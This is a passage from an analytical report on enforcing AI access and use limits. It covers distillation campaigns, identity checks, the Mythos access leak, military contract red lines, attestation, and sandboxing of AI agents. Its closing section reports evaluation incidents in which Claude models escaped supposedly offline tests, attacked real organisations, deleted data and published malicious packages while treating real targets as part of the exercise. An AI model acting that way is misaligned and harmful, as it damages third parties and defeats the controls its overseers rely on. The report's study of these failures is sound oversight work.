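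The campaigns grew after that. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It also found that Moonshot had passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If it spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, well within normal use. A simple volume limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts, which averaged around 800 requests a day at the peak, but not Moonshot's.

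Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argues for tighter export controls on chips. Press reports support the broader claim that users get around the access restrictions. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that the Chinese financial company Ant had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through workarounds. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) adds that Ant and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services.

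Individuals in China can also buy access from brokers who resell account tokens, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

Anthropic has responded by trying to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against the whole group instead of banning one account at a time. It has built classifiers to detect distillation and tightened checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters often exploited. It also shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. When it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity, and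 it bans accounts whose holders fail to provide it.

None of these figures gives a failure rate for the boundary, because Anthropic can count only the fraudulent accounts it found. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that total covers breaches of all its policies, from fraud to regional restrictions.

### What a developer can test before launch

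Testers can most easily check whether the service refuses users who have an attribute it is supposed to block. They can send requests from network addresses in every unsupported country, try to pay with cards issued there, and apply on behalf of a company whose papers show an excluded owner. The service should refuse all of these attempts. These are ordinary software tests, and a single failure points to a specific fault that engineers can fix.

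The test has to cover every route to the model, including the website, the phone app, the API and any cloud company that sells access. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud company have their accounts there, so that company may hold the payment and ownership records that Anthropic would need. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft Azure among the routes that Chinese firms allegedly used. Before launch, a developer can list its cloud partners, write the same restrictions into each contract and run the same refusal tests on each platform, because excluded customers will probably find out if one partner checks only the billing address.

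A developer can also measure error rates on a labelled sample of accounts whose true location or ownership it already knows. For example, it could pay people in unsupported countries to try to sign up through popular proxy services, and ask known customers in supported countries to take the same checks. It could also submit several hundred forged documents to its identity checker and use the 3/n rule to bound their success rate.

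Accounts that the developer has already banned are a plentiful, labelled sample for testing a new detector, but they include only the violators that existing controls caught. The detector could recognise 99 per cent of them and still miss every account of a kind that those controls also missed.

The labelled sample can't show who will borrow, resell or fake an identity after launch, because the developer decides who cheats in the test and how. Once the model is in use, a resident of Singapore can sign up with their own passport, pass every check, and rent out the account a month later, so there is nothing false to detect at sign-up. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reported in November that Chinese sellers were already responding to Anthropic's identity checks with synthetic documents and stand-in account holders.

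### Rare violators among 100 million accounts

Even a good detector can block many more eligible users than excluded ones. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1 per cent belong to excluded users. A detector that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would block 95,000 excluded accounts and 999,000 eligible ones.

| | Accounts | Blocked | Not blocked |
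|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded users | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate users | 99,900,000 | 999,000 | 98,901,000 |

The service blocks 1,094,000 accounts, and fewer than 9 per cent of them belong to excluded users. A test sample with equal numbers of excluded and legitimate accounts would not reveal that most blocked accounts are legitimate, because 99 per cent of the accounts blocked in that sample would be excluded ones. The developer therefore has to estimate what share of its real customers are excluded users, which is difficult when those who evade detection look like legitimate users.

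The 5,000 missed accounts may matter more than they appear to, because the count doesn't show whether they belonged to many people or to one company. Alibaba's first pool had about 5,000 accounts. The boundary would be working quite well if the missed accounts belonged to 5,000 curious individuals, but if they all belonged to one company, it would have failed against exactly the kind of user it was meant to stop.

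Asking suspected violators for identity documents, instead of blocking them at once, reduces wrongful blocks but lets more violators through. If 98 per cent of wrongly flagged users pass the document check, wrongful blocks fall from 999,000 to about 20,000. If half of the flagged violators also pass, using borrowed or forged identities, the number of missed violators rises from 5,000 to 52,500. The service also has to ask more than a million people for their documents.

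Age limits involve a similar trade-off, but the errors depend heavily on how close someone is to the limit. Suppose a tool estimates age from a selfie, with no overall bias and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of three years. If the service admits anyone who appears to be at least 18, it will admit about 25 per cent of people who are exactly 16. Requiring an apparent age of 21 reduces this to about 5 per cent, but it also refuses 84 per cent of people who have just turned 18 and 9 per cent of 25-year-olds. A single accuracy figure averaged over all ages would hide these differences, because it would include people far above the limit, such as 50-year-olds, who are rarely mistaken for children.

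A developer can measure such errors before launch by testing volunteers of known age, and it should report them separately for each year of age near the limit. The results still won't cover a 15-year-old who gets an older sibling to take the selfie.

### Approved customers and the Mythos leak

In an approved-customer programme, the developer admits only customers it has checked, whereas the usual approach is to admit everyone except those it can identify as excluded. Anthropic restricts its adjusted safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences to approved customers, and it offers some models only to chosen partners.

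Two of Anthropic's biology cases show why a developer might want such a list. Researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly with medical goals, in projects connected to state research programmes. The biology classifier let most of the work through by design, since the same work could lead to a painkiller or a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules. Those rules gave Anthropic grounds to act that the classifier did not, but only after Claude had helped with the work. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

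An approved organisation can include many people with access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, an early model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies to help them improve their security. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a handful of users in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was located, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

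The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had apparently used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

If that account is right, testing could have revealed part of the failure. Knowing a model's address shouldn't be enough to use it, because the server can check each login against a list of the models that login may use. Before the announcement, a tester could have taken one login of each type, including contractor logins, and tried to open Mythos with it. But no test could have shown which contractor would share access with friends on Discord.

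David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports this. If each of N people has an independent chance q of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If 2,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 86 per cent. With 10,000 people it is above 99.99 per cent. Real people aren't independent or equally careless, but adding customers still makes a leak more likely. By June the preview had reached roughly 200 organisations, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

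Lindner also said, without giving evidence, that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, whereas rivals took millions of exchanges from its public models. Its monitoring might have missed something, but a short list seems to prevent mass access much better than it prevents a single leak. "No organisation outside the list can use the model at scale" is therefore a more realistic boundary than "nobody outside the list can use it", and the developer can prepare for the first by capping each approved login's usage.

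### OpenAI's rule for intermediaries

Developers often have customers that pass on requests from other users. A model router, for instance, sends each request to one of several companies' models, and an AI gateway gives a firm's software a single connection to many models. These services are legitimate, but the developer may see only the intermediary's account and have no direct way to check who is using the model through it.

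Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required any intermediary to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved providers must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with problems and enforce the rules consistently across their services. OpenAI says it wants to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models.

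OpenAI controls the account but can't identify the users behind it, so the rule makes the company that deals with those users responsible for checking them. It also lets OpenAI test that company's checks first. OpenAI could ask a router to show that it refuses a customer in an unsupported country, and then try to get access itself. The rule also makes enforcement easier, because OpenAI can close an unapproved intermediary's account without having to prove where the end users live.

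OpenAI's approval requirement is weak against intermediaries set up to evade the rules, because they have little reason to apply honestly. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to its owner. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes MiniMax used it to collect training data. Such a company could keep operating without approval, or it could apply and conceal its owner. OpenAI would detect the concealment only if it investigated ownership thoroughly.

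OpenAI exempts apps that only integrate a model to power their own features, which spares many ordinary products from review. It is less clear how the exemption should apply to a "writing assistant" that adds one line of instructions and then forwards whatever the user types, because such an app gives users nearly the same access as a router. The boundary would be easier to test if OpenAI defined direct access by what users can do, such as whether they can send arbitrary prompts and receive the model's unaltered answers.

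Anthropic relies more on prohibition. Its usage policy bans reselling or proxying Claude "through unauthorized means", including services that disguise which product is making the request. Both a ban and an approval rule depend on detecting the intermediaries that ignore them, but an approval rule also produces evidence about honest intermediaries before they start.

### How much identity checking is worth it

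Stricter identity checks would help a company trying to stop industrial-scale distillation by making evasion more expensive, even if no check is perfect. Without them, a reseller can create an account with an email address and a virtual card. Stricter checks would require a convincing forgery or a willing person for each account, and Moonshot's network would have needed 5,380 such forgeries or people. Fewer people would rent out a passport than a spare email address, and those who did could be caught and banned by name.

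The burden falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. In the example with 100 million accounts, the second check collected documents from 999,000 legitimate users to stop 47,500 violators, about 21 to one. Some of those users will have asked about an illness, a divorce or a crime, and may have good reason not to link a passport to their account. If their facial data is stolen, they also can't easily change their face as they could a password.

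Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026, and TechRadar reported that users soon worried about what would happen to their data. According to Anthropic, the company Persona runs the checks and holds the documents and selfies on its own systems, while Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but users have to trust two companies, and a large collection of identity documents is attractive to thieves whichever company holds it.

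For these checks, Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, mobile driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents. These restrictions make forgery harder, but they also exclude eligible people who are waiting for a replacement passport or whose only valid document is on a phone.

Chinese citizens abroad may lose access because of their nationality rather than their location. EconoTimes found that some users kept their access after showing a Chinese passport, while others lost it. One said they passed a check on 31 October but lost their account after a second review on 12 November. These reports don't establish why Anthropic closed the accounts, since it may have had other evidence about location or resale. But if it treated the passport as proof, it was enforcing a nationality boundary, which isn't the one it declared. Nationality is also hard to check at scale, which is why Anthropic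 turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US order on foreign nationals in June.

It seems reasonable to demand identity documents where there is strong evidence of resale or where a model could do serious harm, but not from everyone who wants help with an email. Developers can reduce the harm from these checks by having the identity company return only a yes or no, deleting the images quickly and letting a person review disputed cases. They should also publish how many people they checked, how many accounts they closed and how many closures they reversed on appeal. The number of reversals would be only a minimum count of wrongful closures, because some eligible users will not appeal. By 12 November, Anthropic had released no totals for checks or closures.

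## Hosting limits, military contracts and proof of what is running

A customer can pass every identity check and still use a model for something its developer forbids. The US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) is easy to identify, but whether it uses a model to direct autonomous weapons depends on what its staff and machines do with the model's answers, often on networks that outsiders can't enter. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an arrangement that it said would let the company check for this use.

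### What OpenAI agreed with the Department of War

On 27 February, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War that covers classified systems, and it described the agreement publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The Department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

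OpenAI relies on four things to hold these lines:

- The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices", meaning computers on or near the equipment itself, such as one inside a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own safeguards around the models, including classifiers that it can update.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".
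- OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Department breaks it.

According to OpenAI, the hosting arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Most of this checking would happen during use, so this report counts it as monitoring rather than verification before release. Its independence is also limited, because OpenAI sells the service it is checking. Even so, OpenAI is promising much more than it would with a usage policy alone.

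An amendment announced on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys, but adds nothing about weapons. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

The contract's weapons clause is narrower than the red line. The contract lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes" but forbids using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and senior officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. If they approved such a weapon, the red line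 would still rule out using OpenAI's model to direct it, but the contract might not.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. In the published text, however, only the sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023. The sentence about human control has no date, so the parties could dispute which version applies.

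### Whether cloud-only hosting rules out weapons

An inspector can check before release whether a model is hosted only in the cloud by finding out where the developer stores its parameters, who holds the decryption keys, and whether any account can export the files. Testers can then try to copy the parameters out. As with a test machine that has no internet access, these checks don't require judging a user's intentions.

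OpenAI also concludes that powering a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment". This is true of some weapons, because they could not rely on a data centre. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have less than a second to react, and a drone in an area with heavy jamming may have no connection at all.

Many other weapons could use a model hosted in the cloud. Air forces already fly armed drones by satellite from other continents, which shows that a delay of a second or two is acceptable for much of the work. Suppose a drone circles a town for twenty minutes and sends pictures to a data centre. The model there compares them with a description and returns the position of one truck. Ordinary software passes the position to the drone, and a small guidance program on board steers the missile. The model has chosen the target without human approval while running only in the cloud.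 It could also list targets the evening before, and the drones could then attack them without a connection.

Cloud-only hosting excludes weapons that need the model on board. It also lets OpenAI stop the model from making new decisions. To conclude that the model can't direct weapons at all, an inspector would need to know what happens to its answers after they leave the data centre.

The inspector could check whether a fixed set of applications lets the model direct a weapon without a person's approval. The Department could list every program that may call the model and show where each one sends the output. If any route leads to a weapon, testers could send a dummy target along it and see whether the weapon's controller accepts it without that approval. The result would be good evidence about those programs, but it would be out of date as soon as programmers connected a new one. OpenAI's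 published account doesn't mention such a list.

### What classifiers and cleared staff can see

The text that OpenAI's classifiers classify may not reveal its purpose, since the labels on an aerial photograph can look the same whether or not a weapon will use them. A classifier is more likely to identify the purpose if the instructions mention a missile or the model can call a tool named "release weapon". Even then, it can't determine whether someone will approve the model's choice before the weapon fires.

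Patterns across requests could help show whether a person reads the model's answers before a program acts on them. If a program sends 1,000 images in an hour and acts on each answer within half a second, nobody is reading the answers first. OpenAI would need records of both the requests and the actions to detect this, and the records of the actions may exist only on the weapon's side of the connection.

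OpenAI says its cleared staff are in the loop but doesn't specify whether they see full prompts, how long the logs last, or whether the Department can keep some missions out of the logs. A security clearance alone doesn't give someone access to everything at that level, because they also need a reason to know the particular information. An engineer who found a breach might not be free to describe it to executives who lack clearance, even though those executives would have to decide whether to terminate the contract.

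Anthropic, another supplier, had provided the military with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic could neither read the Department's prompts nor enforce its usage policy by technical means. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't block anything.

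| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Filters | Record risk scores but can't intervene | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers |
| Supplier's view of use | No access to prompts or scores | Cleared staff "in the loop", with unspecified access to logs |
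| Supplier's control after deployment | Can't alter or shut down the model | Full discretion over the safeguards |

OpenAI argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. This record supports that claim about Anthropic, which had a broader prohibition than OpenAI but no means of enforcing it. OpenAI has an enforcement mechanism, but its contract prohibits less, and the mechanism may not detect the facts that matter for weapons.

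Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much harsher in a memo to employees that The Information published. In the memo, as quoted in the district court's order, he called the reported safeguards "safety theater" and much of the messaging about them "straight up lies". Amodei runs a competitor and wrote within hours of losing the Pentagon's business. "Theater" also seems too strong for controls that keep the model off the weapon itself and might catch openly described misuse. But OpenAI has been too confident in its safeguards. Asked whether the deal would let the Department power autonomous weapons, it said it was confident "this cannot happen", but published no test results or failure rates to support that.

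### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic lost its place after refusing a similar contract. In autumn 2025, during talks about offering Claude on a new military platform, the Department demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

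Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Anthropic believed Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Carmakers use similar reasoning when they set an operational design domain. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law wouldn't be enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law didn't anticipate.

Anthropic feared that the Department would develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no wish to do so, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore mostly agreed on the limit but strongly disagreed about who should set it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department.

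The Department also worried that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during fighting. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If that account is right, this was a poor way to manage a boundary, because commanders could not count on the call being answered.

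Part of Michael's evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic tried to stop it.

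A milder version of the problem did occur in 2025 at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. A military customer can measure the rate of such false rejections on its own past tasks and decide whether it is acceptable before lives depend on the model's answers.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Department would label the company a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier from certain contracts. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Department. The Department issued formal designations under two different laws in March,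 and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

### Two rulings on a supplier's control

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found no sound reason to expect sabotage and held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The order left the Department free to choose another supplier.

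Much of the reasoning depended on what Anthropic could do to a model after handing it over. Undisputed evidence showed that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude model. It would have to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud companies would test before approving. By the end of the case, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version.

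Anthropic's lack of access to the running model helped it in court, because a supplier without access can't sabotage a model. But it also meant Anthropic couldn't find out whether the model was choosing targets, so it couldn't verify its own boundary.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a 2–1 decision. It applied a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't keep using old systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"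 and causing military operations to fail. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

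The majority's reading could cause problems for OpenAI. OpenAI's safeguards run while the Department is using the model, and the company can update them at its own discretion, so it seems to have more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. If "manipulate" covers any change that could deny a function, whatever the motive, OpenAI's classifiers might count as manipulation too. A cautious supplier could respond by giving up the controls that would let it check for breaches.

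The Department has a good case. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know beforehand what a tool will refuse to do. But the supplier could keep its limits and still reduce that uncertainty by stating them exactly and letting the Department test them.

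Government lawyers doubted that such testing was possible. At a July hearing they said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They were partly right, because a large test can bound how often a model refuses ordinary military tasks but can't rule out a hidden instruction triggered only by a rare phrase. That limit applies to every supplier's model, though, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

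Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Lin's ruling has removed one designation and the other remains in force.

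### How attestation works

Some of this distrust was about what software was running. The Department wanted to be sure that it was using the model it had tested, and OpenAI needs to be sure that its classifiers stay on. Both could get evidence from attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running.

The process relies on hashes. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. Attestation then takes six steps:

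1. The developer finishes the version it wants to release and testers evaluate it. They record the hashes of everything that affects its behaviour, including the model's parameters, the classifiers and their thresholds, the system prompt and the program that connects them.
2. When the server starts, a protected part of the hardware hashes each component before it runs. It combines the hashes into one measurement by the rule Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)), where cᵢ is the i-th component and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If someone changes, removes or reorders a component, the final measurement changes.
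3. The person checking the server sends it a fresh random number.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a private key that should never leave the chip. Because the number is new, the server can't replay an old report.
5. The checker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, using a certificate from the manufacturer, and compares the measurement with the one from the tested version.
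6. If they match, the checker sends the key that decrypts the model's parameters.

The last step enforces the use of the classifier, because a server without it produces the wrong measurement, never receives the key and can't run the model. The measurement also has to cover files that the server loads later, or an operator could start the approved version and then replace its thresholds.

The Department and OpenAI could also use attestation to control who may change a running system. They could agree that the servers load a new version only if both have signed its measurement. This would prevent OpenAI from altering a filter during an operation, or the Department from removing one, without the other's consent. They would still have to agree on an emergency procedure for a filter that turns out to have a serious hole.

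### Prototypes and their costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to safety tests. The researchers ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even its operator shouldn't be able to read. The hardware then certified which model was tested, on which benchmark, and its score. The auditor could test the model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer the test questions. That would suit a military customer with secret tests and a supplier with a secret model.

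Running a model this way need not slow it down much. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured the slowdown from switching on the protected mode of a widely used AI chip. The slowdown was below 7 per cent for most typical requests and close to zero for the larger models and longer texts.

Physical security is a bigger problem. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, which let them forge reports from machines that had no protection. An attacker has to open the server to do this, so the attack poses little risk if the checker owns the building. But in a classified data centre, the organisation that OpenAI wants to check may control the server.

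With cryptographic proofs of inference, a verifier does not have to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each output, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model produced it from the given input. A provider that used another model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

These proofs take a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the run normally takes less than a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a provider might prove a random sample of its answers but not every answer in a conversation.

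*TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, describes a method that needs much less computation than a proof but gives statistical evidence instead. The provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal computations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 gigabytes for a billion tokens. A checker later runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But the checker needs both the model's parameters and the conversation, and in military work it may be hard to find anyone allowed to hold both.

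### Checking where a chip is

A developer that promises cloud-only hosting may also want to prove that the chips are in a particular data centre. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposed doing this by timing signals. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

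d ≤ v · t / 2

Here, t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or nearly 1,500 if part of the route uses radio. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip appear further away, but can't make it appear closer unless someone has extracted the chip's key and answers from a nearer place.

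The method needs a modest network of servers and little or no new hardware. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional software version for its customers. The location estimate is coarse because real connections take detours and add delays. It can show, for instance, that a chip is in the eastern United States rather than in China, but it can't identify the building.

Timing and attestation together could provide fairly strong evidence that a given copy of a model is running in the approved region with its filters on. They can't show that no other copy exists, because the checker gets no response from stolen parameters on an unregistered machine. Encrypting the parameters and releasing the key only to attested chips makes such theft harder, so the sixth step matters even when nobody doubts the data centre.

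### From the server to the weapon

None of these methods shows what an answer will be used for. In the example of the circling drone, the hardware could correctly attest that the tested model and its classifiers were running in Virginia, and a proof of inference could confirm that this model had returned the truck's position. The attestation and the proof would be equally valid if the position had gone to a relief agency.

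Attestation would have to extend to the program that receives the model's answer to cover the weapons boundary. A weapon's controller could run attested software that rejects any target without a signed approval from a named officer. Engineers could test this before deployment by sending it unapproved targets. OpenAI wouldn't need to see the missions, because the hardware could report only that the approved controller was in use.

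The Department would have to let someone inspect the controller's software and accept a technical limit on its own weapons. It could refuse that limit, as it refused Anthropic's contractual one. The signature would also not show whether an officer had considered the target carefully. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, and the hardware would record every approval as valid.

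## Keeping AI agents off outside networks and systems

In 2026, models at both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real outside systems from tests that were supposed to be offline. This happened even though a ban on live internet access looks much easier to verify than a ban on directing weapons, because the laboratory running the tests controls the machines, network connections and accounts it must inspect.

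### How developers confine an agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model itself only produces text. A separate program, called a harness, reads that text, performs the action it requests and sends back the result. Developers can therefore restrict an agent without changing the model, and they usually combine four methods:

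- They run the agent's commands on an isolated machine, or sandbox, which has no access to the files and programs on other machines.
- They block every outgoing network connection except those on a short list.
- They give the agent only the passwords and keys that its task requires, so that other systems refuse it even if it reaches them.
- They write a list of permitted tools and actions, and the harness rejects any request that isn't on it.

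The methods partly make up for each other's gaps. For example, a permission list restricts little if it includes a command line, because a command line can run almost any program. Security then depends on the sandbox and the network.

Removing every connection is rarely practical, because the model runs on large servers and the sandbox has to exchange data with them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to permit only that connection by default, to keep the keys for it outside the sandbox, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

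In a simple configuration check, an engineer lists every connection the settings allow, starts the sandbox without the model, and tries to reach an outside server using each kind of network traffic. If anything arrives at the server, the boundary has failed. A script can repeat the check before each run.

But the check covers only the routes the engineer thinks of, and it can't show that the sandbox software has no unknown flaws. A stronger agent might take an afternoon to find a flaw that a weaker one might never find, so a sandbox that contains one model can fail to contain its successor, even with the same settings.

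### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic found the first three cases in July 2026 and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the environments.

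Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines had live access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew the machines were connected. The models ran without the filters Anthropic uses on its public products, since the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do unaided.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it treated signs that the target was real |
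|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Stated that the third party was part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
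| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The early Opus 4.6 case, from January, also involved a faulty stop command. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that the task had become impossible. It tried to abort, but the command didn't work because of another error in the setup. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Unable to stop, it first looked for other permitted ways to reach the target, then explored its surroundings and found a way onto the internet. The session ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

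Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, had identified three incidents by 24 July, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

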